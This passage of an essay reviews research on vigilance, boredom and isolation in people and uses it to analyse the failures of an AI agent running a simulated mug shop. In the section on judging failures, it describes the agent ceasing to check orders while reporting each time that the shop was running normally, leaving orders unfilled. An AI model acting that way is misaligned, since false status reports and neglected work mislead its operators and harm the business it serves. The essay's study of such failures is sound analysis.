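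Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965, with a flash of light every 3.5 seconds and a slightly brighter flash as the signal. Again d′ did not fall. They suggested that sensitivity might fall only in tasks that put difficult demands on the senses. This is unlikely, according to the review, because their own tasks were about as hard as those on which Jane Mackworth and Taylor had found a loss. The speed of events was a better guide. In another 1965 experiment, Jane Mackworth found that d′ fell when flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. She later compared a steady clock with the jumping clock that Norman Mackworth had used, and d′ fell only with the steady one. So the original clock test may not involve a loss of sensitivity.

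By 1977 Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, could draw on several dozen studies. Observers consistently became stricter about what they reported as a signal, and this often accounted for the whole fall in hits (signals correctly reported). Where d′, the measure of how well observers distinguish signals from noise, fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

Parasuraman tried to identify which tasks cause that loss of sensitivity. In what Parasuraman called a simultaneous task, everything the observer needs is on display, as when one of two lamps is dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the observer has to compare the display with a remembered standard, as when both lamps are dimmer than usual. Parasuraman's survey of earlier studies found losses of sensitivity only in successive tasks with fast events, at least one every 2.5 seconds. In a 45-minute experiment with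 sounds, hits and false alarms fell in every combination of task and speed, but sensitivity (d′) again fell only in the fast successive task.

In 1995 See and colleagues challenged this picture with a meta-analysis of 42 studies covering 138 conditions. For each condition they divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of random variation. The average was 0.73 and the median 0.55. Because the great majority of conditions showed some loss, including many outside Parasuraman's category, they concluded that observers lose sensitivity on a wide range of watches. The 0.73 is not a drop in d′ itself. The measure of variation probably left out stable differences between people, which would make the effect look larger than a conventional standardised difference. The biggest predicted losses, of about 1.0, still came from fast tasks in which people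 compared a sight or sound with a remembered standard, so Parasuraman seems to have been right about the worst case.

People on watch raise very few false alarms, which also creates a problem for much of the evidence in the meta-analysis. When an experimenter counts none, a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. For example, if an observer's d′ stays at 4 while c rises from 1 to 2, hits fall from 84% to 50%. False alarms fall from about one in 700 non-signals to one in 30,000, but an experimenter who shows 100 non-signals in each period will most likely count zero both times. The false-alarm rate then seems unchanged, so the formulas show d′ falling by 1 and c rising by only 0.5. *Beyond detection rate*, a 2025 paper on these measures, treats the shortage of false alarms as a major limitation of current research.

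Thomson and colleagues made the same objection in 2016, and tested it by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When the analysis covered only the targets and these decoys, people still grew stricter but no longer lost sensitivity. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) defended the older view and criticized the theory and methods of Thomson and colleagues. *The vigilance decrement* agrees that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature. But it also reports that in one large data set, as the objection predicts, the apparent loss of sensitivity occurred only among people who had hardly any false alarms to begin with.

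A better test is to vary how obvious the signals are. McCarley and Yamani (2020), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, had 99 people judge for 20 minutes whether the gap between two dots exceeded a set size. Plotting the share of "yes" responses against the size of the gap gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its top, because people then miss even very large gaps. All three changes appeared between the first four minutes and the last four. The journal version, *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, concluded that sensitivity losses are possible but that lapses also contribute.

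The findings on criterion and lapses have held up better than the one on sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a commentary that applied the same method to 553 people doing another task, found robust changes in both but none in sensitivity. It suggests that the first study's observers had to remember the critical gap, and that their memory of it may have blurred. If so, the loss of sensitivity would be real but confined to successive tasks, much as Parasuraman thought. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, a preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), attributed most of the decline to criterion and lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity, even in conditions meant to provoke one. Its 356 participants judged gaps between dots through visual noise, 40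 times a minute.

How people are asked to respond may also affect the results. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people pressed a key only when an image stayed on the screen for longer than usual. Their d′ fell and their criterion rose. With that method, a missing keypress can mean either that the person judged the image short or that they weren't looking. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) asked for an answer to every image, so that a missing answer stood out. Over time, people left more images unanswered and their criterion rose, but the omissions did not cause that rise, and d′ didn't change. Image durations also differed between the two experiments, so the response method may not fully explain why d′ fell in only one of them.

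On balance, the rise in criterion is the best-established part of the decrement, and the evidence for lapses is now strong. A real loss of sensitivity is still plausible for fast tasks that depend on a remembered standard, but assuming one in other tasks would be risky.

### Why people get worse

The criterion may rise because people start a watch expecting more signals than they get, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Craig reviewed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. People who train with frequent signals also detect more of them later, whatever the rate in the test. If this explanation is right, part of the decrement is hardly a failure, since a packer who has learned that cracks are rare has good reason to want more evidence before rejecting a mug. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of theories, also reports a motivational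 explanation, in which people become more cautious to keep their errors down.

Something else must cause lapses and any true loss of sensitivity. One explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the observer can replace it. Another is that the task demands too little, so the mind wanders. In a more recent version of this second explanation, the observer's capacity stays the same but control over it weakens, and more of it goes to private thoughts. A third explanation, based on opportunity cost, is that attention given to the clock isn't available for anything else, and other uses of it look better as the watch goes on without reward. Boredom might then be the feeling of missing those other uses, though it can also be a motive in its own right.

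The accounts differ in what they predict, at least in simple form:

| Account | Rest | Pay | A harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Restores performance, and longer rests restore more | Helps only partly once resources are low | Makes the decline steeper |
| Underload and mind-wandering | Helps by breaking the monotony, so any change might do | Helps if it keeps the mind on the task | Makes the decline gentler, up to a point |
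| Opportunity cost | Helps if watching seems more worthwhile afterwards | Restores performance, if the pay is good enough | Makes the decline steeper unless the reward rises too |

Supporters of each account could probably adjust it to accommodate results that don't fit. Frankmann and Adams complained in 1962 of "a casualness of formulation" in theories of vigilance, and that criticism still partly applies.

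Studies of rest breaks give mixed support to the idea that performance declines because a mental resource is depleted. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely, and McCormack found in 1958 that reaction times improved more after a longer interruption than after a shorter one. But Jenkins found the same year that interrupting observers for 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced the decline, and 30 seconds is a short time to replenish a resource that takes half an hour to run down. Mackworth's telephone message improved performance without giving observers any rest.

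An experiment by Reteig, van den Brink and colleagues, reported in *Sustaining attention for a prolonged period of time increases temporal variability*, tested the effect of pay more directly. People worked for 80 minutes without a break, and after 60 minutes the experimenters unexpectedly offered them money to do better. Their self-reported motivation returned to its initial level and stayed there. Their performance also improved, but it didn't return to its initial level, and in the last ten minutes it fell to its lowest point of the session. If people had only stopped trying, the money should have fully restored their performance. A defender of opportunity cost could reply that the sum was too small, or that people overstate their motivation when asked, but the decline at the end still looks more like depletion.

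The results on difficulty are confusing. Fast events and reliance on memory make the decline steeper, which is consistent with the depletion account. When Jerison gave observers three displays to monitor instead of one, performance fell from the first signal. But Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 signal sources on watches lasting several hours and found little or no decline, although their observers missed many signals throughout. Loeb and colleagues found that a little extra mental work helps, but that the decline returns beyond a fairly low level. "Difficulty" may cover too many things, since a fainter signal and an extra rule both make a task harder, but only the rule gives the observer more to think about.

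Grier et al. (2003) argue against underload because people who have just finished a watch rate it as mentally demanding. According to the National Academies chapter, watches generally score higher than mental arithmetic on NASA's workload questionnaire. But the two main contributors to those scores are mental demand and frustration, and underload could also produce a high rating, since forcing oneself to keep looking at something dull is hard work. The evidence on lapses in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* seems to count against depletion, or at least against the version in which depletion makes signals harder to tell from non-signals. The paper favours an explanation that combines changes in expectation with mindlessness. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that no single theory would cover everything, and research since then hasn't made that look wrong.

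Knowledge of results should help under nearly all these accounts, so it is a good remedy, but its success does little to show which account is right. It tells people how common signals really are, reminds them what one looks like, breaks the monotony, and shows that someone is tracking their performance. That last effect may matter a good deal. In a study by Klinger, a companion improved an observer's performance only if the companion could see how well the observer was doing. Training with feedback can also improve performance on a watch. In the mug shop, a person who skips the nine o'clock check gets no feedback. If an order was waiting, nothing on the screen will later show that someone should have seen it at nine, and the person may reasonably conclude that the check was a waste of time.

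### From the clock to the mug shop

The timing of the vigilance decrement limits what it can explain. The decrement appears within minutes and is usually complete in little more than half an hour, whereas the vending-machine agents became less active after about 120 simulated days. Calling the agents' decline a vigilance decrement relies on the shape of the curve, which is weak evidence about the cause. Jumping spiders show a similar curve. In one comparison, their detection rate fell from 57% to 40% over about twelve minutes, while people's fell from 80% to 70%. Dolphins have kept detecting tones for 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with one half of the brain at a time. The measures d′ and c can be calculated from a model's responses as well as a person's, but they describe performance without explaining it.

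The mug shop should also be easier for a person to watch than Mackworth's clock, because an order stays on the page until someone deals with it, while a skipped step of the pointer left no trace. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals persist. A 1977 report for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, raised a similar caution. Laboratory watches typically use brief signals close to the limit of what people can perceive, while the report dealt with air traffic controllers who oversee automatic equipment and only occasionally have to step in. Somebody who opens the order page on day 40 will very probably see the orders, so the danger is that nobody opens it.

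Jerison and Pickett came close to this problem in 1963, when they proposed studying the observer's decision to attend to the display separately from the judgment of what it shows. An experimenter with a clock on the wall can mostly only infer that decision from missed signals, but the mug shop's software can log every time a person or an agent opens the page. Their distinction is probably the most useful idea in the literature for judging the agent's failure. It also means that a d′ calculated from missed orders would be misleading, because it would combine the checks that never happened with any orders that someone looked at and overlooked.

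Results are less consistent when people judge symbols rather than sights and sounds, and an agent's work consists almost entirely of symbols. In a 1984 experiment, Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when a signal was any pair differing by no more than one, but improved when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Other researchers failed to reproduce the improvement. Some later studies with symbols found the usual decline, and some found almost none. A few of the "symbolic" tasks may have mainly tested eyesight, because the characters were blurred or crowded together.

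Gyles, Yamani and McCarley ran a more careful version in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. They asked people to imagine monitoring a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four clearly printed three-digit numbers, drawn from a distribution that averaged 490 normally and 510 during an attack. They estimated the average of the four and pressed a key if it suggested an attack. Attacks made up 20% of the trials, and participants got no feedback. Among the 180 people in the analysis, the share of attacks they detected fell by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes, which is consistent with no change.

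The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and during lapses people became less likely to guess "attack". They also got slightly better at estimating the averages, which partly offset the lapses. The practice session may have caused some of the change in guessing, because half its trials were attacks and people then had to learn that the real rate was lower. Gyles and colleagues kept the watch to twelve minutes so that online volunteers wouldn't drop out. The study is decent evidence that performance on a numerical task need not decline much in that time, but it can't support any conclusion about a watch that lasts an afternoon.

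Most of the other watches lasted under two hours, and people on them had to detect something, not run anything. Hits and false alarms have no obvious meaning when the task is to choose a supplier or set a price. A few studies come a little closer to working conditions. Soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty became slower to spot targets, and the researchers recommended limiting such duty to an hour. Warm and colleagues had people work three 12-hour days in a row, alternating one-hour watches with data entry. The participants reported growing more drowsy and strained both over each day and from one day to the next. The monotony and hours in that experiment begin to resemble the mug shop's, but the agent kept opening the order page for 37 days longer than the experiment lasted.

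## What boredom and isolation do to people at work

A person who stops opening the mug shop's order page is more likely to be bored than unable to spot an order. Isolation might make the boredom worse or do harm of its own. Researchers have mostly studied boredom and isolation separately, observing bored people for minutes or hours and isolated people for months.

*The Unengaged Mind*, a paper that draws together several older theories, defines boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity." Someone dozing on a beach does very little but isn't bored, because they don't want to do anything else.

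The main current account of boredom's causes is Westgate and Wilson's *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018). They argue that people get bored when they can't keep their attention on an activity, or when it serves no goal they value. Attention slips when a task demands too little of the mental resources a person has available, as counting ceiling tiles does, or too much, as with a lecture in a language the listener half understands.

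The mug shop may well bore people in both ways. Checking the order page takes almost no thought, and after two weeks of mostly empty pages it can start to seem pointless. If the owner explains what a late order costs the business, the check may feel worthwhile again, but it will be no easier to concentrate on. Giving the person more to do might hold their attention without making the empty pages seem more important.

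### Boredom, fatigue and low arousal

Boredom is easy to mistake for fatigue because both can make someone inattentive late in a shift. But a tired person needs rest, while a bored person wants a change and might be glad of harder work. *Sound and Silence*, a study of people doing a dull task online, notes that boredom goes with agitation and anxiety as well as fatigue, so it isn't simply a sluggish, low-arousal state. A bored clerk might slump in the chair or start rearranging the stockroom, and an observer who looks only for drowsiness will miss the boredom in the second case.

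Researchers have sometimes overlooked the difference between boredom and fatigue. In experiments on self-control, people typically do one tiresome task and then perform worse on another, which many psychologists took as a sign that the first task was draining. *Bored into depletion* argues that this research has largely ignored boredom, which could produce some of the same results. Long watches raise a similar problem. According to *On the Function of Boredom*, people on watches of about 90 minutes report more boredom as their performance falls, but they presumably get more tired as well. One rough way to separate the two is to offer a different job that is just as demanding, which should revive someone who is bored but not someone who is exhausted.

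Boredom can also make people rush. *Bored participants biased data* cites research in which bored participants put speed ahead of accuracy, and in which people who bore easily differed from those who don't. So if a person in a human baseline starts rushing through the order page, that may be as much a sign of boredom as a skipped check.

### Alone with a shock button

In experiments for *Just think* (2014), the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues left students alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, without their phones, to entertain themselves with their thoughts. On average, the students rated their enjoyment at about 5 on a nine-point scale. When another group tried it at home, 32% admitted to cheating, for instance by looking at their phones. In a small comparison, 15 people who only thought rated their enjoyment at 3.2 on average, while 15 who could read, listen to music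 or browse the web rated theirs at 6.9.

The best-known of these experiments added an electric shock. Participants felt the shock once and said whether they would pay to avoid feeling it again. Then they sat alone for 15 minutes with a button that delivered it. Of the 42 who had said they would pay, 18 pressed the button at least once (12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women). One man pressed it 190 times. Wilson and his colleagues concluded that many participants found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that it drove them to shock themselves.

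Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, pointed out that most of the 42 participants never pressed the button and only 17% pressed it more than twice. The participants had also rated the shock only slightly below neutral for pleasantness. When asked why they had pressed the button, 14 of the 18 who pressed it mentioned curiosity about the shock or its effects. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that everyone had already felt the shock, and that people who were enjoying their thoughts would be unlikely to interrupt them to find out whether it still hurt. They also doubted that people can report their own motives reliably.

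Later experiments suggest that curiosity explains the shocks better than boredom does. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, made the shock slightly painful for each person, and 62 of 70 people still shocked themselves. The participants had four buttons, for weaker, familiar, stronger and random shocks. Somebody who only wanted a distraction should have stuck to the weakest, but most people tried all four. In another experiment one button did nothing, and 30 of 34 people still gave themselves shocks. They pressed most often in the first few minutes, before boredom had much time to build up. Helping people to think pleasant thoughts didn't significantly reduce the shocks.

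When Eder and colleagues let people try every shock beforehand, the share who shocked themselves fell from 89% to 80%, as expected if curiosity was the motive. Their statistical test found this drop significant, but it treated the 89% as an exact figure even though it came from only 70 people. The drop is not statistically significant after allowing for chance in both groups.

The preference for having something to do is much better established than the wish to escape from thinking. *Cross-cultural consistency and relativity in the enjoyment of thinking versus doing* (2019) reports an experiment with 2,557 people in 11 countries. In every country, people enjoyed thinking for pleasure less than doing something. The experiment didn't include the shocks. Nearly a third of the students who tried Wilson's task at home admitted to cheating by getting up or finding something else to do, in a session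 of 15 minutes at most. This is perhaps the most useful result for a human baseline, because a person alone at the mug shop's screen can hardly be expected to do nothing else for 40 days.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) tested people on a job more like the mug shop. Each participant supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The software did most of the work and needed the operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, though a few figures differ.

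The operators chose areas to search, labelled whatever the vehicles found and approved attacks on hostile targets. Hart slowed the vehicles to a tenth of their speed in an earlier study and released the four hidden targets one per hour, so that nobody could finish early. Thirty people produced usable results. They received $125 each, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card. They worked three to a room on separate missions, with snacks, their own phones and books, and a second screen connected to the internet.

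Hart estimated from video recordings that people gave the mission their full attention for 34% of the time. They divided their attention for another 22%, for example by eating while they watched, and were distracted for the remaining 44%. One person slept for nearly half an hour. Full attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off, yet Cummings and colleagues found that people generally responded faster to the system's prompts as the session went on. Someone who looks away between events hasn't necessarily missed any, so idle time is hard to interpret without a record of late responses.

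People also did more than the task required. The mission needed less than 2% of their time, but they spent about 11% of their time operating the system, whether the prompts came every 10 minutes or every 30. Those who did more were better at finding and destroying targets. But they were worse at keeping track of the targets they had found, apparently because their extra instructions kept interrupting a plan that the software could carry out better alone. A bored person in the mug shop might do similar damage by changing prices that were already right.

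The winner concentrated on the mission for 75% of the session. The runner-up scored almost as well while spending about two hours in a political argument, during which he turned back to his screen roughly 42 times an hour. The woman he was arguing with used the pauses in the conversation to look at a project on her laptop instead, and she didn't finish in the top eight. Cummings and colleagues concluded that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. That is plausible, but with only 30 people looking for four targets each, luck could have strongly affected the scores. Hart also found that people who concentrated more tended to score better on searching and destroying, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

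For someone planning a baseline, the spread of results may matter more than the best performers' strategies. Compared with an earlier, busier version of the mission, the quiet one had both the best and the worst scores, and five of the 30 people destroyed no hostile targets. A baseline with only one volunteer could therefore make people look far better or far worse than the agent. Personality may explain some of the spread. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that the top performers tended to be conscientious, and a person who volunteers for 40 days of checking an order page may well be more conscientious than most.

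### Experienced pilots on watch

Volunteers in a drone simulation might not care much about the task, but airline pilots have better reasons to pay attention. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, observed 16 airline pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Each watched while another pilot flew, and had to call out as the aircraft approached an assigned altitude. They missed 35 of 142 callouts, even with a colleague beside them and an experimenter behind them.

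The pilots' performance didn't decline during the flights, which lasted about 16.5 minutes on average. That is short, although vigilance often declines within 15 minutes. Casner and Schooler suggest that the pilots avoided this decline because other duties kept interrupting their monitoring. But those duties also led to missed callouts. Pilots who were talking or operating equipment when a callout was due made it 42% of the time, compared with 82% for those who were only monitoring.

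About every two minutes, the experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and 36% of the answers had nothing to do with the flight. Wandering thoughts did the most harm during arrivals, when altitude callouts followed one another without a break. In that phase, pilots made 91% of the callouts due just before they reported thinking about the flight, but only 68% of those due just before they reported thinking about something else. During the approach to the airport, pilots did most of their daydreaming while waiting for instructions, and it did no visible harm. Neither daydreaming nor other duties could explain 12 of the 35 missed callouts.

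When the automation was flying the aircraft, both pilots had much the same job of watching it, but the same people reported wandering thoughts 41% of the time when their role was to monitor and 21% when they were officially flying. Casner and Schooler suspect that being assigned to monitor makes people feel less involved. If so, a volunteer who believes they are running the mug shop may stay more alert than one who believes they are watching a screen for an experimenter, even if both see the same pages.

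### Months away from everyone but the crew

All these people could go home the same day. Longer isolation varies a good deal. An isolated person may have no company, no freedom to leave, or almost nothing to see or hear, though members of an isolated crew still have each other for company.

In 2010 six men entered a mock spacecraft in Moscow and stayed for 520 days, about as long as a return trip to Mars. During the simulation, called Mars-500, they ran experiments and did maintenance, and their messages to mission control were delayed. Basner and colleagues gave them regular questionnaires and short alertness tests (*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars*, 2014). One man reported mostly mild symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks. Another developed lasting insomnia and was often less alert as a result. Two of the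 six showed no disturbance or distress during the 17 months.

Six men are too few to estimate how common each outcome would be, but the differences among them are hard to dismiss because they lived in the same rooms for the same length of time. The crew also reported about five times as many conflicts with mission control as with each other. Working with someone at a distance, like the managing agent in Project Vend, can evidently be a separate source of strain.

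Antarctic winter crews provide a larger sample. They spend months in the dark, often with no way out before spring. *Psychological effects of polar expeditions* (Palinkas and Suedfeld, 2008) describes poor sleep, low mood, trouble thinking clearly and friction within the group. About 5% of people on polar expeditions meet the criteria for a psychiatric disorder, while others come home feeling healthier and more self-reliant. Stations screen their applicants, so an unselected group might do worse. Some symptoms may also come from cold, darkness and changes in thyroid hormones rather than isolation.

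The American explorer Richard Byrd spent much of the Antarctic winter of 1934 alone in a hut, recording the weather, and became weak and confused. The main cause was carbon monoxide from his stove and generator, but anyone judging only from his increasingly erratic radio messages could easily have blamed the solitude. Byrd hid his illness from the base because he didn't want his men to risk a rescue in the dark, but they became suspicious and came anyway.

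### Almost nothing to see or hear

At the other extreme, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal removed nearly all variety from what people could see, hear and touch. Bexton, Heron and Scott (1954), in *Effects of Decreased Variation in the Sensory Environment*, paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small lit room. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes, cardboard cuffs limited touch, and a fan's hum masked most other sounds. The students could get up to eat and use the toilet.

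Few lasted more than several days, although the pay was good. They became restless, found it hard to follow a train of thought and did worse on some mental tests. Some listened repeatedly to recordings they would normally have found tedious, including a talk for young children on the dangers of alcohol. Many had hallucinations ranging from dots and patterns to whole scenes. One student saw squirrels marching across a snowfield with sacks over their shoulders.

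Some effects reported in later experiments of this kind may have come from what people expected. Orne and Scheibe tested this in 1964 by putting 20 volunteers, one at a time, in an ordinary room for four hours. Half first went through alarming preparations, which included a medical history, a tray of emergency drugs and a panic button. The experimenters told the other half they were a control group. The first group showed more of the symptoms associated with sensory deprivation, although they had experienced little of it. Warning a volunteer about the dangers of 40 days alone could create some of the same symptoms.

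The McGill students also had far less to perceive than anyone in the mug shop, where the screen at least changes when an order arrives, so their hallucinations are weak evidence of how a person would behave there. Their decision to leave is more relevant, because it shows that decent pay may not keep people in a dull enough place.

### Solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement can't leave, and they typically spend about 23 hours a day alone in a cell with little to do, often for months. For *Psychopathological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (1983), Grassian interviewed 14 such prisoners in Massachusetts and described severe anxiety, hallucinations, confusion, paranoia and trouble concentrating. Haney later interviewed 100 randomly chosen prisoners in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay in California. Of these, 84% reported confused thinking and 41% hallucinations.

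These accounts can't show how much of the harm came from isolation, because neither study followed a comparison group of other prisoners over time. Grassian's interviewees were also suing over their conditions, which gave them a reason to stress the damage. New York City's jail records provide evidence that doesn't depend on interviews. Kaba and colleagues (2014), in *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates*, found that 7.3% of jail stays included any solitary confinement, but these stays accounted for 53.3% of acts of self-harm. The association remained after they adjusted for serious mental illness and length of stay. Some prisoners may have hurt themselves to get out of solitary. That would still be a grave result of the practice, but a different one from losing touch with reality.

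In *A Longitudinal Study of Administrative Segregation*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2013) found much less decline among prisoners in solitary confinement than they had expected. They gave about 250 male prisoners in Colorado a questionnaire on psychological symptoms at intervals over a year. Some were in solitary, some in ordinary prison units and some in a prison for people with special needs. The prisoners in solitary didn't deteriorate faster than the others, and on average every group improved slightly.

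Critics, including Grassian, argued that the comparison was badly compromised. Many of the men had already spent time in punishment cells before their first questionnaire, so the worst changes might have happened before anyone measured them. Some men in the comparison groups also spent part of the year in isolation. The main results relied on questionnaires that prisoners filled out for researchers connected with the prison system, and critics said the analysis gave too little weight to records of psychiatric emergencies.

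These objections are serious enough that we can't safely conclude that solitary confinement does little harm, but they don't turn the results into evidence of rapid decline. The Colorado study is a good reason to doubt that nearly everyone in isolation gets steadily worse, while the clinical reports and jail records are good reasons to believe that some people are severely harmed. Neither kind of evidence covers the skipped checks or abandonment relevant to the mug shop, because a prisoner has no job to neglect and no way to quit.

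### Donald Crowhurst's two logbooks

Donald Crowhurst had a job to do alone and could quit, though quitting would have serious consequences. In October 1968, he left England in a newspaper's race to sail around the world alone and nonstop. His boat was unfinished and soon leaked. He might drown if he continued into the Southern Ocean, but he faced financial ruin if he turned back, because his sponsor could make him buy the boat.

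In *The Strange Last Voyage of Donald Crowhurst* (1970), Tomalin and Hall reconstructed what happened from Crowhurst's papers. In December he began to radio false positions, and claimed a record 243 miles in one day. He stayed in the Atlantic while he worked out an invented route, and kept his true positions in a separate log. From January he sent no messages for nearly three months, and in March he landed secretly in Argentina for repairs. Nobody ashore could check where he was, and his press agent embellished some of the reports.

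Crowhurst apparently planned to finish behind the leaders, so that nobody would look closely at his logbooks. Then another competitor, Nigel Tetley, pushed his damaged boat too hard because he thought Crowhurst was catching up, and it sank. Crowhurst was now likely to win the prize for the fastest voyage. In late June he began writing a long and increasingly disordered essay about time, God and escaping from the body. His last entry is from 1 July 1969, and a passing ship found the boat empty nine days later.

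Crowhurst's case shows that a person left alone with a failing task can send months of false progress reports and then write page after page of cosmic speculation. It doesn't show how often people would do this. Writers tell his story because it is extraordinary, and they don't write books about the honesty of sailors who reported their positions accurately. His eight rivals in the race don't provide a rate either, since they had different boats, debts and temperaments. One of them, Robin Knox-Johnston, spent 312 days alone and finished. Another, Bernard Moitessier, had a good chance of winning the prize for speed but abandoned the race and sailed on to Tahiti because he was happy at sea.

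The case doesn't isolate a cause either. Crowhurst was alone, but he was also in debt, in danger and trapped by his own lies, and any of these might have contributed to the breakdown. He had a radio and people to talk to for much of the voyage, but nobody had an independent report of the boat's position to check his against.

### The missing combination

These settings differ in length, company and work, and none of them reproduces the mug shop:

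| Setting | Length | Company | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock-button experiment | 15 minutes | None | None |
| Drone supervision | 4 hours | Two others in the room | A prompt every 10 to 30 minutes |
| Flight monitoring | About 16.5 minutes at a time | Co-pilot and experimenter | Altitude callouts |
| McGill experiment | Up to several days | Very little | Occasional tests |
| Mars-500 | 520 days | Five crewmates | Experiments and maintenance |
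| Antarctic winter | Several months | Station crew | Running the station |
| Solitary confinement | Often months | Mostly guards | Little or none |
| Crowhurst's voyage | 8 months | Radio contact, with long gaps | Sailing |

Crowhurst's situation seems closest to the agent's, but sailing gives constant feedback. He could tell within seconds if he had set a sail badly, whereas a missed order may produce no sign at all. Crews have company, and prisoners usually have no task. The laboratory jobs are more like the agent's work, but they last less than a day. I have found no controlled study in which people worked alone for weeks with almost no feedback, and ethical limits now make such a study difficult.

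Combining the existing results, such as the drone operators' 44% distraction and the Antarctic crews' 5% rate of psychiatric disorder, wouldn't produce a forecast for day 40 of a long solitary job. The effects of boredom and isolation may combine in unexpected ways. For example, an isolated worker might welcome a dull job because it gives the day some structure. People on a long solitary job can also do things that a four-hour session rules out, such as inventing a routine, writing themselves a checklist or deciding in week two that the pay isn't worth it.

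## Deciding whether a failure is shared with people

Without a study of people in anything like the mug shop, anyone judging the agent's failure has to reason about causes. It is easy to find people who, like the agent, skip checks, repeat things that didn't work and report that all is well when it isn't. Finding out whether they do so for a similar reason usually takes an experiment.

### A procedure in four steps

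The first step is to describe the failure without mental terms. "The agent lost interest in the shop" already contains an explanation. A better description, which could also fit a person, is that from day 40 the agent never requested the order page, answered each prompt by saying that the shop was running normally, and left eleven orders waiting. Nicknames need particular care because they affect which human comparison comes to mind. "Context anxiety" suggests a nervous employee, while "finishes early when little room is left" might suggest somebody who writes less as they run out of space on a form.

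The next step is to find the closest human behaviour under the same conditions. For the mug shop, a clerk who stops checking the page is a closer match than a radar operator who misses a blip, because the agent never looked at the page. The clerk might stop because the page is nearly always empty, or because a note said that orders now come by email. A bored clerk would probably miss a few checks before stopping altogether, while one who trusted the note would stop at once, as the agent did. The note is therefore the more promising explanation.

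The third step is to list the possible causes on each side, and what each one predicts, before changing anything. Otherwise almost any result will seem to fit the explanation the judge already preferred.

The next step is to change one condition for both agents and people and compare how much each group improves, even if they start at different levels. Suppose 30% of agents and 50% of people still open the order page on day 40. A daily list of missed orders raises those figures to 65% and 85%, a gain of 35 points for each group. A week off raises the people's figure to 80% but leaves the agents' at 30%. A lack of feedback may well be a shared cause, while the week off removed something that affected only the people.

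The same change can help a person and an agent for different reasons. A telephone call might help a clerk by breaking the monotony, but help an agent only by changing the text it reads. A matching response is therefore weaker evidence that a failure is shared than a different response is that it isn't.

### Causes found only in models

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), models beat typical human scores on most working-memory tests, but this didn't come with better results on tasks that require holding back an automatic response. In *CogBattery* (2026), a set of psychological tests for models and people, models recalled an average of 13.5 words after one look at a list of 16, while people recalled 7.2. People then gained about one and a half words with each repetition, and models didn't improve.

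A model loses whatever drops out of its context window, but the text that remains can also cause errors. *Unable to Forget* (2025) describes how older values of an item interfere with a model's recall of the latest one, and a longer window doesn't by itself solve the problem. This might be why vending-machine agents misremember prices, since many old prices may still be in the context window. People experience the same kind of interference, so misremembering a price could be a shared failure even when losing a policy or order history that has dropped out of the window isn't.

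A model's own earlier mistakes, when they remain in its context, can be another cause. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task takes no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet when the models answered without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

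The chance of error on each turn went up as runs went on, though even a small, constant chance would eventually have spoiled most runs. Earlier wrong totals don't explain the increase, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to whatever total it already had.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that the history contained either no mistakes or a chosen share of them, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with a flawless history, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, which is an effect of length. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), were almost perfect with a flawless history, but they too became less accurate as the share of mistakes rose.

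Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from how models learn. Much of their training consists of predicting how a text continues, and the most likely continuation of a page of wrong sums may be another wrong sum. They note that people usually get better at a task with practice. A person can also lose heart after a string of mistakes and make more, but the cause is different and probably depends on the person knowing about the mistakes.

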